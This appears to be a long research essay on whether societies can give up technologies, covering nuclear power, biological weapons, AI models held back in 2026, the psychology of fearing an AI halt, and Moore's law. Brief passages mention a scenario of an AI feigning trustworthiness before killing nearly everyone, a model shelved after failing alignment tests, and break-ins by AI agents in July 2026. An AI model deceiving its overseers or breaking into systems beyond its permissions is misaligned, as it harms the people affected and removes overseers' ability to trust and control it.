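Nuclear power is the case where countries most clearly lost something by giving up a technology. AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023) compares France, which gets about 70% of its electricity from reactors, with countries that turned against them. Italians voted against nuclear power in 1987, after the Chernobyl disaster, and Italy closed its last plant by 1990. When a later government planned new reactors, 94% of voters rejected them. Germany decided to give up nuclear power after the Fukushima accident in 2011 and scheduled its last closures for April 2023.

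Societies can evidently give up useful technologies, though not always wisely. According to a study cited by AI Impacts, closing half of Germany's nuclear reactors added $1.6 billion a year in operating costs and $1.8 billion a year in climate damage, and led to about 1,100 more deaths a year from air pollution. The benefits, mainly less nuclear waste and a lower risk of accidents, were worth about $0.2 billion a year. The costs were therefore about 17 times the benefits, even without counting the deaths.

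The American case is less clear. The United States never banned nuclear power, but it has completed only two reactors begun since 1978, both in Georgia. AI Impacts blames safety rules that kept getting stricter, sometimes while a plant was under construction. Reactors begun in the late 1970s took 2.4 times as long to build as those begun in the 1960s and cost nine times as much. The New Atlantis' *A Nuclear Renaissance?* puts more weight on the utilities' discovery that new plants cost over twice what they had expected. Two leading manufacturers received 115 reactor orders from 1970 to 1974, but only 13 from 1975 to 1978.

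The two explanations overlap, since strict rules were one reason for the high costs. But if utilities stopped buying reactors mainly because they were a bad investment, America's experience is only partly a case of restraint.

Limiting the use of a technology can also slow its development, as it did with nuclear reactors. Korzekwa (2023) notes in *What we've learned so far from our technological temptations project* that reactors became cheaper as companies built more of them, until about 1970. After that, engineers had fewer chances to learn, so reactors stayed expensive, which gave utilities another reason not to build them.

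Supersonic airliners had a similar mix of problems. Congress stopped funding Boeing's design in 1971 amid protests about noise and cost, and in 1973 regulators banned civil aircraft from flying faster than sound over American land. Concorde carried passengers from 1976 to 2003, but only 14 Concordes entered airline service. The American ban was still in force in June 2025, when President Trump ordered regulators to repeal it.

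Concorde burned so much fuel that it might have remained a luxury even without the ban, and passengers could take a slower, cheaper flight. But the ban closed routes across America to any successor, so manufacturers had little reason to find out whether they could build a better plane.

### Biological weapons and mirror bacteria

Restraint failed most seriously with biological weapons. The United States renounced them in 1969, and an international ban, the Biological Weapons Convention, came into force on 26 March 1975, but it had no inspectors. *Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences* (Imperiale and Casadevall, 2025) contrasts the convention, an agreement between states, with the Asilomar meeting a month earlier, which individual scientists had organised.

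The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention and then secretly expanded its weapons programme, which came to employ tens of thousands of people. In 1979, anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The authorities blamed contaminated meat, and Russia did not admit the truth until 1992. Ken Alibek, a senior scientist in the programme who moved to the United States, said he had believed the Americans were cheating too.

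This is what sceptics expect to happen to an AI treaty, and what the race game predicts when neither side trusts the other and nobody can check compliance. But the Soviet programme did not force the United States to restart its own, and the United States did not lose the Cold War for lack of biological weapons. It could do without them largely because it had nuclear weapons.

In the most recent attempt at restraint, scientists opposed a technology that did not yet exist. Many of the molecules in living things come in left-handed and right-handed forms, and life uses only one form of each. A *mirror bacterium* would use the opposite forms, which might let it evade immune systems and natural predators. In December 2024, 38 scientists, including some who had worked towards mirror life, argued in *Science* that nobody should create such bacteria. They asked funders not to support the work, but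 saw no need to stop research on individual mirror molecules, which might make useful drugs.

They thought mirror bacteria were probably at least a decade away, so two years without any is a weak test. But an early decision is easier to keep, because few people have yet staked careers or money on the technology. Heninger, in *Muddling along is more likely than dystopia*, argues that regulators can prevent an invention much more easily than they can stop it from spreading. Few countries have the money, skills and institutions to invent something difficult, but many can copy it.

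An early taboo can also end quickly. Climate scientists largely avoided research on cooling the Earth with reflective particles until Paul Crutzen, an influential atmospheric chemist, published a paper on it in 2006. Korzekwa reports that the number of papers on the subject grew more than twentyfold within two years.

### Technologies too powerful to refuse

The founders of Mechanize argue that people give up only technologies that have good substitutes or offer no quick, overwhelming advantage, and the cases so far mostly support this claim.

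| Technology | Who enforced restraint | How long it held | Main substitute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA | Biologists | Seven months, then guidelines | Other experiments |
| Human cloning | Governments and doctors | Since the 1990s | Other fertility treatment |
| Heritable gene editing | Scientists, then courts | Three years before the first known breach | Embryo testing |
| Nuclear power | Voters, governments and regulators | Decades in Italy | Coal, gas and renewables |
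| Supersonic airliners | Congress and regulators | About 50 years over American land | Slower aircraft |
| Biological weapons | Governments, without inspectors | Since 1969 in the United States, never in the Soviet Union | Nuclear weapons |
| Mirror bacteria | Scientists and funders | Since 2024 | Individual mirror molecules |

*Challenge trials* of Covid-19 vaccines fit the objection less well. In these trials, researchers deliberately infect volunteers to find out quickly whether a vaccine works. Korzekwa thinks they might have brought Covid vaccines forward by more than a month. AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* estimates the loss from doing without them at $1 trillion to $10 trillion and at least 100,000 lives. Any country that got vaccines sooner could have reopened sooner, yet nobody ran a Covid challenge trial until after regulators had approved several vaccines.

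The benefit was large and quick, and no other kind of trial was as fast. But most of it would have gone to the public rather than to the drug companies that had to take the risk. Korzekwa considers this the biggest reason to doubt AI Impacts' cases, because a technology can be worth trillions to society without giving any one person or company a strong incentive to pursue it. AI companies expect to keep much more of the value they create.

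Maas counts between 31 and 38 nuclear weapons programmes that states started or considered, and they abandoned most of them. Only nine countries have nuclear weapons today, though Mechanize uses these weapons as its example of a technology too powerful to refuse. Harrison writes in *Efficacy of AI activism* that Sweden could build a bomb by the late 1950s but gave up its programme in 1968. Its leaders feared that a small arsenal would cost too much and might draw Sweden into a war. South Africa built six bombs and then dismantled them around 1990.

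These cases show that a government can refuse even an extraordinarily powerful weapon. But Sweden was not competing to dominate the world. The United States and the Soviet Union were, and they built tens of thousands of warheads. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) cites work by Zaidi and Dafoe on the years just after 1945, when the great powers briefly but seriously discussed avoiding an arms race. The review also cites a warning that rivals won't see a proposal as fair if it locks in one country's lead, which is a problem with chip controls too.

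There is no clear case so far in which the strongest rivals all gave up a technology that each thought would be decisive. The inevitability claim is still defensible in this narrow form, but the broad claim that humanity builds whatever it can is wrong.

Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, takes a position between these two in his book *The Coming Wave*, arguing that *general-purpose technologies*, which people can use throughout the economy, always spread eventually. The Ottoman Empire, for example, eventually got its first Turkish-language printing press in 1727. Harrison replies that this may take a year, a decade or 300 years. Harrison also points out that individual inventors developed many earlier general-purpose technologies, whereas only a few very large companies build frontier AI. That should make it easier for governments to find the people they need to stop.

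Maas nevertheless thinks AI lacks several features that made restraint easier in the past. Many abandoned projects belonged to a single institution and would not have earned anything for years. AI companies can sell each improved model, and if one company stops, others continue.

Grace's best reply is that an AI that would destroy its makers is no more worth building than a machine nobody wants. But as in the race with China, leaders will only hold back if they believe the danger is that great.

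### AI models held back in 2026

In June 2026, the US government began restricting access to frontier AI. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) describes how the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models on 12 June, forcing the company to withdraw them from public use. The administration was worried about the models' ability to hack computers. Two weeks later, at the government's request, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners. By 8 July, the administration had approved a broad launch.

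These measures restricted who could use finished models, not what the companies could train next, but they could still have slowed development indirectly. Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* quotes the investor Paul Kedrosky, who called the restrictions "hugely bearish", because AI companies may be worth less if the government can delay their best products. Less investment would eventually mean fewer chips for research. Nuclear power shows that such an effect can be large, but it took years of lost orders, whereas GPT-5.6 waited about 12 days for approval. A company can also keep using an unreleased model in its own research, which matters more as AI does a larger share of that research.

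OpenAI's decision about GPT-6.1 Astra was closer to voluntary restraint. The company had planned to release the model in October but shelved it because it fell short of OpenAI's standards in alignment tests (Reuters, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, September 2026). OpenAI gave up potential sales, but it released a substitute, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. Here too, the company held back only a release, whereas Anthropic slowed development itself, though only slightly, when it postponed its next training run by six weeks.

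Limits on data centres affect development more directly. The city of St. Charles, Missouri, adopted a one-year moratorium on new data centres in August 2025, and legislators in several states, including New York and Georgia, proposed statewide ones in early 2026. Data Center Watch, which tracks local opposition, counted $64 billion worth of American projects that met opposition and stalled or failed between May 2024 and March 2025. Most were delayed rather than blocked. Residents tend to object to noise, water use and higher electricity bills, so a company that doesn't want to move elsewhere may win them over by paying for its own power. Local limits can therefore make frontier AI slower and more expensive to develop, but they don't stop companies from building more capable models.

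### What would settle the question

Historians could get a better answer by choosing their cases before looking at the outcomes. For example, they could list everything that engineers in 1960 expected to be feasible within 20 years and that a government or company wanted. They would then use documents from the time to judge how large an advantage each technology was expected to give, and only afterwards check which ones were built. If nearly all the technologies expected to give a decisive advantage were built on time, that would strongly support Mechanize's claim. If many were not, the claim would be hard to defend.

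Even then, AI might be an exception, because restraint also depends on enforcement. *The Closing Window* (Peter Barnett, 2026) examines how governments could lose the ability to enforce limits on AI. (This Barnett works at MIRI and is not the co-founder of Mechanize.) Training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 specialised chips, which inspectors can find, but the finished model can run on a few. Its weights also fit on an ordinary hard drive, so nobody could prove to a rival that every copy was gone. A limit would therefore work best if it came before anyone trained a dangerous model, as with mirror bacteria.

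It would also get harder to enforce every year. Barnett cites estimates that better algorithms cut the computing power needed for a given level of ability by a factor of 3 to 60 a year. A training run that needs 100,000 chips today would need only one chip after about ten and a half years at the slower rate, or after less than three years at the faster rate.

The most direct test of the inevitability claim would be an agreement between the United States and China to limit training, with inspectors in both countries' data centres. If the agreement kept one of them from building a model it badly wanted, and lasted long enough that either could otherwise have built it, even the narrow form of the claim would be false. If one of them trained the model in secret, much as the Soviet Union did when it made anthrax weapons, that would be the best evidence yet for inevitability.

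## Why a halt can frighten people more than the technology does

Any agreement to limit AI needs leaders willing to sign it, and some people fear stopping AI more than they fear the technology. They may have good reasons, such as a rival who might cheat or patients who would die waiting for a cure. But people can also keep a belief because it comforts them, or come to like something because they think it is bound to happen. Psychologists have studied both tendencies, mostly without AI in mind.

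These experiments measure how volunteers react on average, so they can't show why a particular executive or campaigner holds a view. No published experiment seems to measure the fear of an AI halt directly.

### Belief in progress as a comfort

According to terror management theory, people cope with knowing they will die by holding more tightly to the beliefs of their culture. Bastiaan Rutjens and two colleagues at the University of Amsterdam tested whether belief in progress works this way in *Things will get better* (2009). In their first experiment, described in Pacific Standard's *Fearing Death?*, 33 women wrote about either their own death or dental pain, and later read an essay arguing that human progress is an illusion. Those who had written about death agreed with the essay less than those who had written about dental pain. In a second experiment, reading the essay made thoughts of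 death come to mind more easily. In a third, strengthening people's belief in progress weakened the effect of reminding them of death.

If progress comforts people in this way, the prospect of ending it might well upset them. But *A march to a better world?* (Pyszczynski et al., 2016) found that thinking about death raised belief in social and moral progress but not in scientific and technological progress, and only among people with weak religious beliefs. A halt to AI would therefore threaten this comfort mainly for people who expect AI to make society better as well as richer. The method of reminding people of death is also in some doubt, because few replications have been preregistered and several of those found no effect.

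Experiments about control have produced more favorable results for technology. *Compensatory control* is the theory that people who feel they lack control believe more strongly in outside sources of order, such as God, government or progress. *Start making sense* (Rutjens, 2012) reports four experiments on this theory, which Rutjens and his colleagues first published in 2010.

In the first experiment, 36 people, most of them young women, recalled either a recent event they could not control, such as missing a train connection, or one they could. They then read the essay against progress and rated its author from 1 to 9. Those who had recalled a lack of control gave the author 4.42 on average, while the others gave 5.63. In the second experiment, 155 people gave reasons why the future is either controllable or uncontrollable. Those who had argued that it is uncontrollable again rated the author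 lower (4.06 against 5.01). They rated the author of an essay attacking the Dutch railways no lower than the others did, so feeling powerless had not simply made them harsher toward critics in general.

The third experiment compared 25 students on a plane with 18 on a university campus. The passengers felt less in control and believed more in progress, scoring 4.13 on a seven-point scale compared with 3.41 for the students on campus. This is weaker evidence, because Rutjens did not randomly assign students to the plane, and students going on holiday may be optimistic anyway.

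In the last experiment, 94 people ranked research areas for funding, and those who had recalled a lack of control gave stem cells and nanotechnology higher priority. Some of the 94 also drew lines showing how they expected technology to develop up to 2100, on a graph with room for a rise of about 18 millimetres. Those who had recalled a lack of control drew an average rise of 17.8 millimetres, and the others drew 14.1.

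One task in that experiment resembles the choice between technology and restraint. Participants ranked three ways to cut carbon emissions: developing hybrid and electric cars, charging drivers for using roads, and limiting the days on which people could drive. Both groups liked the cars best, but people lacking control ranked them first more consistently (an average rank of 1.08 against 1.26). They may have found a technical solution more comforting than a restriction. However, few people see hybrid cars as a danger to civilisation, so the result doesn't show what participants would choose if the technology itself were the threat.

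These effects are suspiciously large. In the first experiment, the two groups differed by almost one standard deviation, a measure of how much individual answers vary. With about 18 people in each group, an experiment has an 80% chance of detecting an effect roughly that big and a lower chance of detecting a smaller one, so small experiments that do find an effect tend to exaggerate it. A corrected analysis of 55 studies that threatened people's sense of control found an average effect of about 0.38 standard deviations. Reliably detecting an effect that size takes about 110 people in each group.

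The best-known experiment on compensatory control, which concerned belief in God, had nine people in each group. In *Compensatory control and religious beliefs* (2019), Hoogeveen, Wagenmakers and colleagues, including Aaron Kay, who had led the original study, repeated it with 829 people in the Netherlands and the United States. They found moderate to strong evidence that the effect was absent. Americans who generally felt less in control did believe more in a controlling God, but Dutch people did not. Nobody seems to have repeated the experiments about progress with so many people. Their findings could still be right, but they used much the same method and kind of sample as the original study.

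Surveys avoid the problem of small samples, but their results can be hard to interpret. *Belief in scientific-technological progress and life satisfaction* (Stavrova, Ehlebracht and Fetchenhauer, 2016) found that this belief predicted life satisfaction better than religious belief did, both in a representative Dutch sample and in 69 of 72 countries. People who believed in progress also felt more in control of their lives, whereas the believers on the plane felt less in control. Compensatory control can explain both results if people turn to progress when they lose control and then feel better. But a theory that fits opposite results needs a stricter test, such as following the same people for several years. Perhaps people whose lives are going well find it easier to believe that the world is improving.

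Even if compensatory control is real, it doesn't specifically predict a fear of halting AI. A person who feels powerless about AI might take comfort in believing that engineers will solve every problem, but could take just as much comfort in a government strong enough to stop those engineers.

### Coming to like what seems certain

People may persuade themselves that something they can't have is bad, as Aesop's fox does with the grapes, or that something they can't avoid is good. Kay, Jimenez and Jost (2002), in *Sour Grapes, Sweet Lemons, and the Anticipatory Rationalization of the Status Quo*, tested both reactions during the week before the American presidential election of 2000. They gave 288 people at an airport, a shopping mall and Stanford University one of five invented expert forecasts, ranging from a clear win for Al Gore to a clear win for George W. Bush. The more likely a Gore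 victory seemed, the more desirable Republicans found it. Democrats responded to a likely Bush victory in the same way, though less strongly. The ratings of people who supported neither party didn't vary with the forecast.

In a second experiment, 203 Stanford students read that there was a 20%, 50% or 80% chance of a rise or cut in their tuition fees. Students who read about a large rise minded it less when it seemed more likely, but likelihood made no difference for a small rise. The effect was modest, with the combination of likelihood and size explaining about 6% of the variation in ratings that other factors had left unexplained.

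A later study gives a reason to doubt that people will react to AI in the same way. If they did, those who hear that it is inevitable would come to like it more, and those whose lives it will change most would shift furthest. In *Reactance Versus Rationalization* (2012), Laurin, Kay and Fitzsimons told 76 students that lower speed limits in cities would improve safety. One group also read that the government would definitely lower them. Another read that it would do so if officials voted for the change, which they probably would. Frequent drivers who read that the change was certain liked it more than those told nothing about a new law, and those who read that it was only probable liked it less, by about the same amount.

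The researchers repeated the test with 258 Americans and a ban on using phones while driving. People facing a definite ban said that using a phone in the car mattered less to them, while those facing a probable ban said it mattered more, even if they had read that officials were unlikely to reject it. Neither effect appeared when the ban was in India, so participants were not just inferring that a definite ban must be sensible. Laurin's explanation, in the Association for Psychological Science's *People Rationalize Situations They're Stuck With*, is that fighting something unavoidable is pointless, while wanting a threatened freedom more motivates people to defend it.

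The two studies' results conflict for outcomes that are likely but not certain. Students became more accepting of a large fee rise when it had an 80% chance of happening, while drivers became more hostile to a ban when it was very likely. One possible reason is that the fee rise was only a cost, while the ban would take away something people were used to doing. AI could feel like either. An office worker might see it as a change in prices and methods, while a translator might see it as the end of her freedom to practise her trade.

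A halt is also a restriction, at least for people who build AI or look forward to better versions of it. Laurin's theory predicts that they will resist a halt most when governments *might* impose one. But once a halt is certain, many of them should begin to accept it.

Laurin later studied what happens when a policy takes effect, in *Inaugurating Rationalization* (2018). The Association for Psychological Science's *People Rationalize Policies as Soon as They Take Effect* describes three field studies. In San Francisco, people surveyed just after a ban on selling plastic water bottles began viewed it more favourably than people surveyed a week earlier. After Ontario banned smoking in parks and on restaurant patios, smokers reported having done less of their smoking in those places before the ban. Americans viewed Donald Trump's presidency more favourably in the three days after his 2017 inauguration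 than before it, even if they had wanted another candidate. Laurin concludes that polls taken before a policy starts overestimate how much opposition it will meet.

The table applies these findings to AI.

| What people hear | What the experiments predict | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| AI will certainly keep advancing | They like AI more, especially if it affects them | Both earlier studies |
| AI will probably keep advancing | They like it more, or resist it | The studies conflict |
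| Governments may halt AI | People who value AI value it more | Laurin and colleagues, 2012 |
| A halt has begun | They mind it less than they expected | Laurin, 2018 |

All four predictions are uncertain, and reactions may also depend on how people hear the news. *Response to restrictive policies* (Laurin, Kay and colleagues, 2013) found that people reacted favourably to restrictive policies when nobody drew their attention to the restriction, or when they were mentally busy. AI that arrives in a routine software update might therefore meet less resistance than AI that politicians debate on television. Reactions also vary by issue. *Dreading Congestion Pricing?* (Association for Psychological Science) notes that American support for abortion rights rose in the year after *Roe v. Wade*, but that attitudes shifted less after the Supreme Court legalised same-sex marriage.

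Two attempts to replicate related research have failed. FORRT's *Victim Derogation and Victim Enhancement as Alternate Routes to System Justification*, an entry in an atlas of replications, records that a Japanese team failed in 2026 to reproduce another of Kay's results, on how people defend their society when it seems under threat. *When replication fails* (Sleegers, 2024) discusses the largest attempt to repeat a classic experiment on cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of holding beliefs that clash with one's actions. That attempt also failed, which is relevant because Kay and colleagues had built partly on dissonance theory. Neither failure directly concerns the experiments on elections, fees or driving, but they are a reason for caution about small studies of this kind.

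### What people do when they hear about AI

The most direct test would tell some people that AI is inevitable and others that it is not, then ask how they feel about it. Researchers have come close to doing this. UC Merced's *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025) describes a survey experiment by the political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang, in which people read forecasts that transformative AI would arrive at dates from 2026 to 2060. Earlier dates made them slightly more worried but did not significantly change their views about government safety nets. Because the forecasts differed only in the date, the experiment reveals little about the effect of believing that AI is certain to arrive. But there was no sign that earlier dates made people more comfortable with it.

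People may also respond to a future they can't control by giving up on politics. *Perceiving AI as labor replacing reduces democratic legitimacy* reports a survey of 37,079 people in 38 European countries, who tended to think AI replaces work rather than creating it. In experiments with 1,202 people in Britain and 1,200 in the United States, the idea that AI replaces workers lowered satisfaction with democracy and made people less inclined to engage in the politics of technology. Armin Granulo, one of the researchers, suggests in the University of Vienna's *Perceiving AI as a job killer negatively influences attitudes towards democracy* that telling people AI's path is "not predetermined" could change such beliefs.

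*When the Future Feels Foreclosed* (Siebold, Witschas and Mühlhoff, 2026), a study with German pupils aged 15 to 18, uses the term "AI resignation" for a similar reaction. It describes how young people can experience AI as an overpowering and seemingly inevitable force that leaves them little power over the future. Qualitative work like this can't show how common the feeling is or whether claims of inevitability cause it, but it suggests that people can stop resisting AI without coming to like it, which the experiments on sweet lemons would not detect.

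Attitudes over time don't fit the sweet-lemon theory well either. *Reduced AI Acceptance After the Generative AI Boom* (2025) compares two surveys of the Swiss population, one from before the launch of ChatGPT and one from after. The share of people who found AI "not acceptable at all" rose from 23% to 30%. If seeing AI everywhere made people feel stuck with it and therefore like it, that share should have fallen. But people had also seen more of AI's mistakes by then, which could have hidden a small sweet-lemon effect.

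### Losses, rivals and personal stakes

*Loss aversion* is the tendency to mind losing something more than we would enjoy gaining it. Someone who already counts on AI to cure her illness may experience a halt as losing the cure. Her neighbour, who never expected one, only misses a possible gain. If people weigh losses twice as heavily as gains, the halt feels twice as bad to her as to her neighbour, even if the cure would be worth the same to both.

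Loss aversion may make people fear a halt because they would lose AI's promised benefits. But people can also lose their jobs or their lives to AI, so loss aversion should make them fear the technology as well. It favours continuing only for people who find the benefits easier to imagine than the dangers. This explanation is plausible, but there is no direct evidence that it applies to AI.

The evidence is better for *status quo bias*, a preference for sticking with an earlier choice. Piara, Lam and Feldman repeated four scenarios from a classic 1988 study with two groups of just over 300 Americans, and found the bias in three, including decisions about budgets and investments. The status quo is harder to identify for AI. To a researcher whose company trains a bigger model every few months, stopping would be the change. Someone who has only just got used to chatbots might instead see the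 next, much stronger model as the change. The bias could therefore lead the people who build AI to fear a halt and many others to welcome one.

Fear of being left behind is another plausible explanation, and many people who have it are reasoning correctly. For example, a country that pauses alone in the race with China can fall behind. Fear that is emotional rather than calculated should persist even after inspectors confirm that the rival has stopped. There seems to be no research on whether it does.

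A personal stake in AI could affect how people view a halt through either reasons or feelings. In the experiments by Kay and colleagues, people adjusted their views only when an outcome mattered to them, which suggests that those whose work or wealth depends on AI might be especially quick to see its advance as good. This evidence is indirect, and the *Pacing the Frontier* letter is a counterexample. The more than a thousand employees who signed it had careers, and often shares, that depended on AI, yet they asked for tools to slow it down. They may be unusual, since employees who feared a slowdown had no comparable letter to sign.

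Patients are different, because someone with a fatal disease has an obvious reason to oppose any delay to a possible cure and needs no hidden motive. A survey could easily test whether seriously ill people are more opposed to a pause than others are.

### How many people fear a halt?

Polls suggest that most Americans would rather restrain AI than speed it up. In July 2023, YouGov polled 1,001 American voters for the AI Policy Institute, a group that favours regulation. About 72% preferred to slow AI development down and 8% to speed it up. In autumn 2025, the Future of Life Institute, which had organised the 2023 letter calling for a pause, surveyed 2,000 American adults about AI more capable than humans. About 64% thought it should never be developed, or not until it was proven safe, and about 5% wanted it developed as fast as possible.

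Both organisations wanted restrictions, and the wording of their polls may have encouraged the answers they got. Still, better wording seems unlikely to have turned 5% or 8% into a majority. Both polls were also taken before the break-ins by OpenAI's agents in July 2026 and the calls for a slowdown that followed.

*Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a more recent academic survey, conducted in seven countries, that used a milder question: "to what extent do you agree or disagree that AI requires regulation?", on a scale from 1 to 7. Support for regulation was broad, and higher among people who saw AI as a high risk and people who knew more about it. Political ideology made no difference. The link with knowledge counts against the idea that only ignorance makes people wary. But "regulation" covers everything from labels on AI-generated pictures to a complete ban, and many people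 who dread a halt would agree that AI needs some rules.

*Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025) analyses American support for slowing AI down and for banning some advanced kinds. People who saw greater risks in AI were more likely to support both measures. This is consistent with their support coming from beliefs about danger, though a general dislike of AI could also lead people both to see greater risks and to support the measures.

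British people are worried too, mostly about work. In a 2026 survey launched at a King's AI summit and reported in Computing's *UK public gripped by fear over AI's impact on jobs*, 57% of the public expected AI to cause widespread unemployment, while 17% thought it would create at least as many jobs as it removed. One in five members of the public and one in three university students expected jobs to disappear fast enough to cause civil unrest. These findings don't show that people would welcome a halt. A worker can fear both that AI will take her job next year and that her firm will close if it falls behind foreign competitors.

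Pollsters ask much less often whether people think anyone *can* stop AI. If most of the 72% who wanted slower development thought slowing it was impossible, they might never vote or campaign for it. Politicians would then see little demand for a policy that most voters prefer.

Few survey respondents who are asked about slowing AI down have to think about medicines that would arrive later or pensions invested in technology shares, and support would probably drop if they did. Someone can also want AI to develop more slowly and still be alarmed by a total, worldwide stop.

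Even so, the polls make it unlikely that most people fear a halt more than they fear AI. Those who do seem to be a minority that includes some investors, officials and technologists with far more influence over AI than the average voter. If so, theories that everybody clings to progress predict more fear of a halt than there is. Rutjens's experiments, which used ordinary young people, would suggest that a fear of stopping is widespread, but it hardly shows up in the polls.

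### Explaining the fear of AI instead

Other writers think the fear of AI is what needs explaining. The journalist and priest George Pitcher (2026), in *AI alarmism is all too human*, calls it "a toxic mixture of eschatological hysteria and Luddism" ("eschatological" means concerned with the end of the world). He compares it to the paranoia of people who believed Covid vaccines contained Bill Gates's microchips. He also suspects that the industry spreads frightening stories to keep attracting attention and investment.

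Pitcher's favourite past panic is the Millennium Bug, a fault in how computers stored dates that people feared would crash aircraft and set off nuclear attacks on 1 January 2000. He worked on the problem in the British Cabinet Office, and says that nothing of the kind happened "because we were on top of it". But that makes it a poor example of hysteria, because alarmed people found a real fault and spent a lot of money fixing it in time. People who worry about AI would like much the same to happen again.

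The psychologist Steven Pinker (2026), in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, separates AI safety from predictions of doom. He opens with an AI Futures Project scenario in which an AI pretends to be trustworthy, cures most diseases, and then kills nearly everyone with biological weapons in 2030. Pinker has doubted such stories since his 2018 book *Enlightenment Now*, where he attributes much pessimism about the world to how easily people remember disasters. That bias is real, but nobody remembers an AI disaster on this scale. If memory is misleading people here, it must be memory of films, novels, or smaller accidents.

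Some evidence links temperament to views of AI. *Most Americans don't fear an AI apocalypse, according to new research* (Hedrih, 2026) describes a June 2023 survey of 402 American adults, in which people who were less neurotic and less lonely viewed AI's large-scale effects more favourably. Most participants were fairly optimistic and rejected extreme negative views. This is consistent with the polls, since somebody can expect AI to turn out well and still want it to come more slowly. The survey shows that anxious and contented people disagree about AI, but not whether anxious people exaggerate the danger or contented people underestimate it.

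Neither kind of explanation can show that the feared danger isn't real. Suppose someone puts the chance that AI is very dangerous at 10%, then learns that many people are afraid of it. If people are twice as likely to be afraid when the danger is real, the chance rises to 18%. If an anxious temperament would have made them just as afraid either way, their fear is no evidence, and the chance stays at 10% rather than falling to zero.

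Showing that progress comforts people who fear a halt would be a reason to give their fear less weight, but it wouldn't change how strong their arguments about rivals, cures and permanent bans are. The fear of AI and the fear of halting it probably both have psychological causes, so those causes don't favor either side, and people still have to judge the arguments.

### An experiment on the fear of stopping

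Researchers could test the psychological explanation much more directly. Each person in a representative sample would read a short text saying that AI will certainly keep advancing, that it probably will, or that societies can choose whether it does, or else a text on an unrelated subject. Before reading, half of each of the four groups would recall an event they could not control, and the other half would recall one they could. Everyone would then rate their fear of more capable AI and their fear of a halt on the same scale.

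If compensatory control plays a role, recalling a lack of control should increase the fear of a halt more than the fear of AI. If people come to like what seems certain, the first text should make AI more attractive than the third does. The second text would help resolve the conflict between the fee and driving experiments.

In the last and most useful part, participants would read about a halt designed to meet the usual objections. In this scenario, inspectors have confirmed that China has stopped too, existing medical AI stays in use, and the halt ends after two years unless legislators renew it. People who fear a halt for those reasons should then fear it much less. If their fear hardly changed, something other than their stated reasons would probably be sustaining it, although some might not believe that China had stopped.

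To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.2 standard deviations between any two groups, the researchers would need about 390 people in each of the eight groups, or about 3,100 in all. They would also need a separate sample of AI employees and investors, because an experiment on the general public could miss a fear concentrated among the people who build and fund AI. Busy executives rarely volunteer for such studies, but if a government imposed a waiting period on new models, researchers could survey staff at the affected companies the week before it began and again the week after, as Laurin did with smokers in Ontario.

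## Does belief in progress set the pace of the AI boom?

Beliefs about AI can change how fast it develops only if they change what people do. Engineers may work to a deadline because they expect their rivals to meet it. Investors may pay for data centres before there are customers to use them, and legislators may choose not to regulate the industry because they think a law would achieve nothing. A forecast that comes true because people act on it is called a *self-fulfilling expectation*.

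Most forecasts that come true aren't self-fulfilling. An astronomer who predicts an eclipse doesn't cause it. To show that belief in progress sets the pace of AI, someone would need evidence that AI would have developed more slowly if people had expected less of it.

### From promise to deadline

The sociology of expectations studies how forecasts about technology affect the people who make and hear them. Its central claim is that promises turn into requirements. Van Lente (1993) made this claim in *Promising technology* and later developed it with Arie Rip, another Dutch scholar of technology. Suppose some chemists say that a new membrane could purify water cheaply. A funder who believes them will ask for something more specific, such as a membrane that filters a certain amount of water by a certain year. The chemists didn't have to make the promise, but now they have to keep it. If they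 meet the target, they can promise more and ask for more money, but if they miss it, they have to explain why or promise less.

Van Lente followed this process in a research project at the Dutch chemical company AKZO, in the field of membrane technology, and in the worldwide race for high-definition television. In the television race, expectations made European companies and governments work faster, but on the wrong system. They developed an analogue system, partly for fear of a Japanese one, and abandoned it in 1993 after American companies had turned to digital television.

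In October 2025, Altman announced that OpenAI aimed to have an automated "research intern" by September 2026 and a full AI researcher by March 2028. Nobody had required either date, but the announcement made them deadlines that investors and staff could hold the company to. OpenAI reported in *Research acceleration* (September 2026) that it had met the first goal. The deadline may have sped up the work, or Altman may have chosen a date he already expected to meet.

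### Moore's law

Moore's law is the best-documented case of a forecast that became a timetable. In 1965 Gordon Moore, then at the chip maker Fairchild Semiconductor, predicted that the number of components on a chip would double every year for ten years. In 1975, by then a co-founder of Intel, he worked out where the growth since 1960 had come from. *Moore’s Law and the Economics of Semiconductor Price Trends* (Flamm, 2004) gives his figures. Components were packed 32 times as densely, chips were 20 times as large, and cleverer design had contributed a factor of about 100, for a total increase of about 64,000 times. Moore thought cleverer design could contribute at most another factor of four, so he lowered his forecast to a doubling every two years.

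Flamm, an economist, writes that there was "nothing inevitable" about Moore's law and no physical reason for it. He suggests that until the end of the 1980s it worked as a "self-reinforcing expectations mechanism". Each company scheduled its next chip for the date Moore's law implied because it expected its competitors to do the same. A slower schedule might have been more profitable if everyone had kept to it, but a company that slowed down alone would have been selling old chips against new ones. (The race between countries has the same structure.)

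Moore encouraged these expectations. *Driving Semiconductor Innovation* (Lécuyer, 2020) argues that Moore designed the law partly as a tool to sell chips and beat other companies. Intel relied on other firms for its materials and manufacturing equipment, and those firms had to start work years before Intel could use the results. Moore and his closest associates therefore promoted the law throughout the industry. Chip makers later put the schedule into a national roadmap, which American companies began in 1992, and an international one, which ran from 1998 to 2016, according to the Semiconductor History Museum of Japan. Bits&Chips' *Gordon Moore (1929-2023) saw the future* quotes Moore as saying that his law "almost drove the semiconductor industry rather than just recording its progress".

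If each generation of chips halves the cost of a component, a new generation every three years lowers the cost by 21% a year, and one every two years lowers it by 29%. After ten years, the component costs about a tenth of its original price on the three-year schedule and a thirty-second on the two-year schedule. The industry switched to the faster schedule in the mid-1990s, soon after it had begun to coordinate its research through the roadmap. Flamm thinks the announcement of new targets may have sped up the industry by convincing suppliers that the pace was about to increase. But Korean and Taiwanese manufacturers were also becoming stronger, which would have pushed American companies to hurry anyway. Mollick (2006) likewise credits foreign competition with turning Moore's law into an accepted fact.

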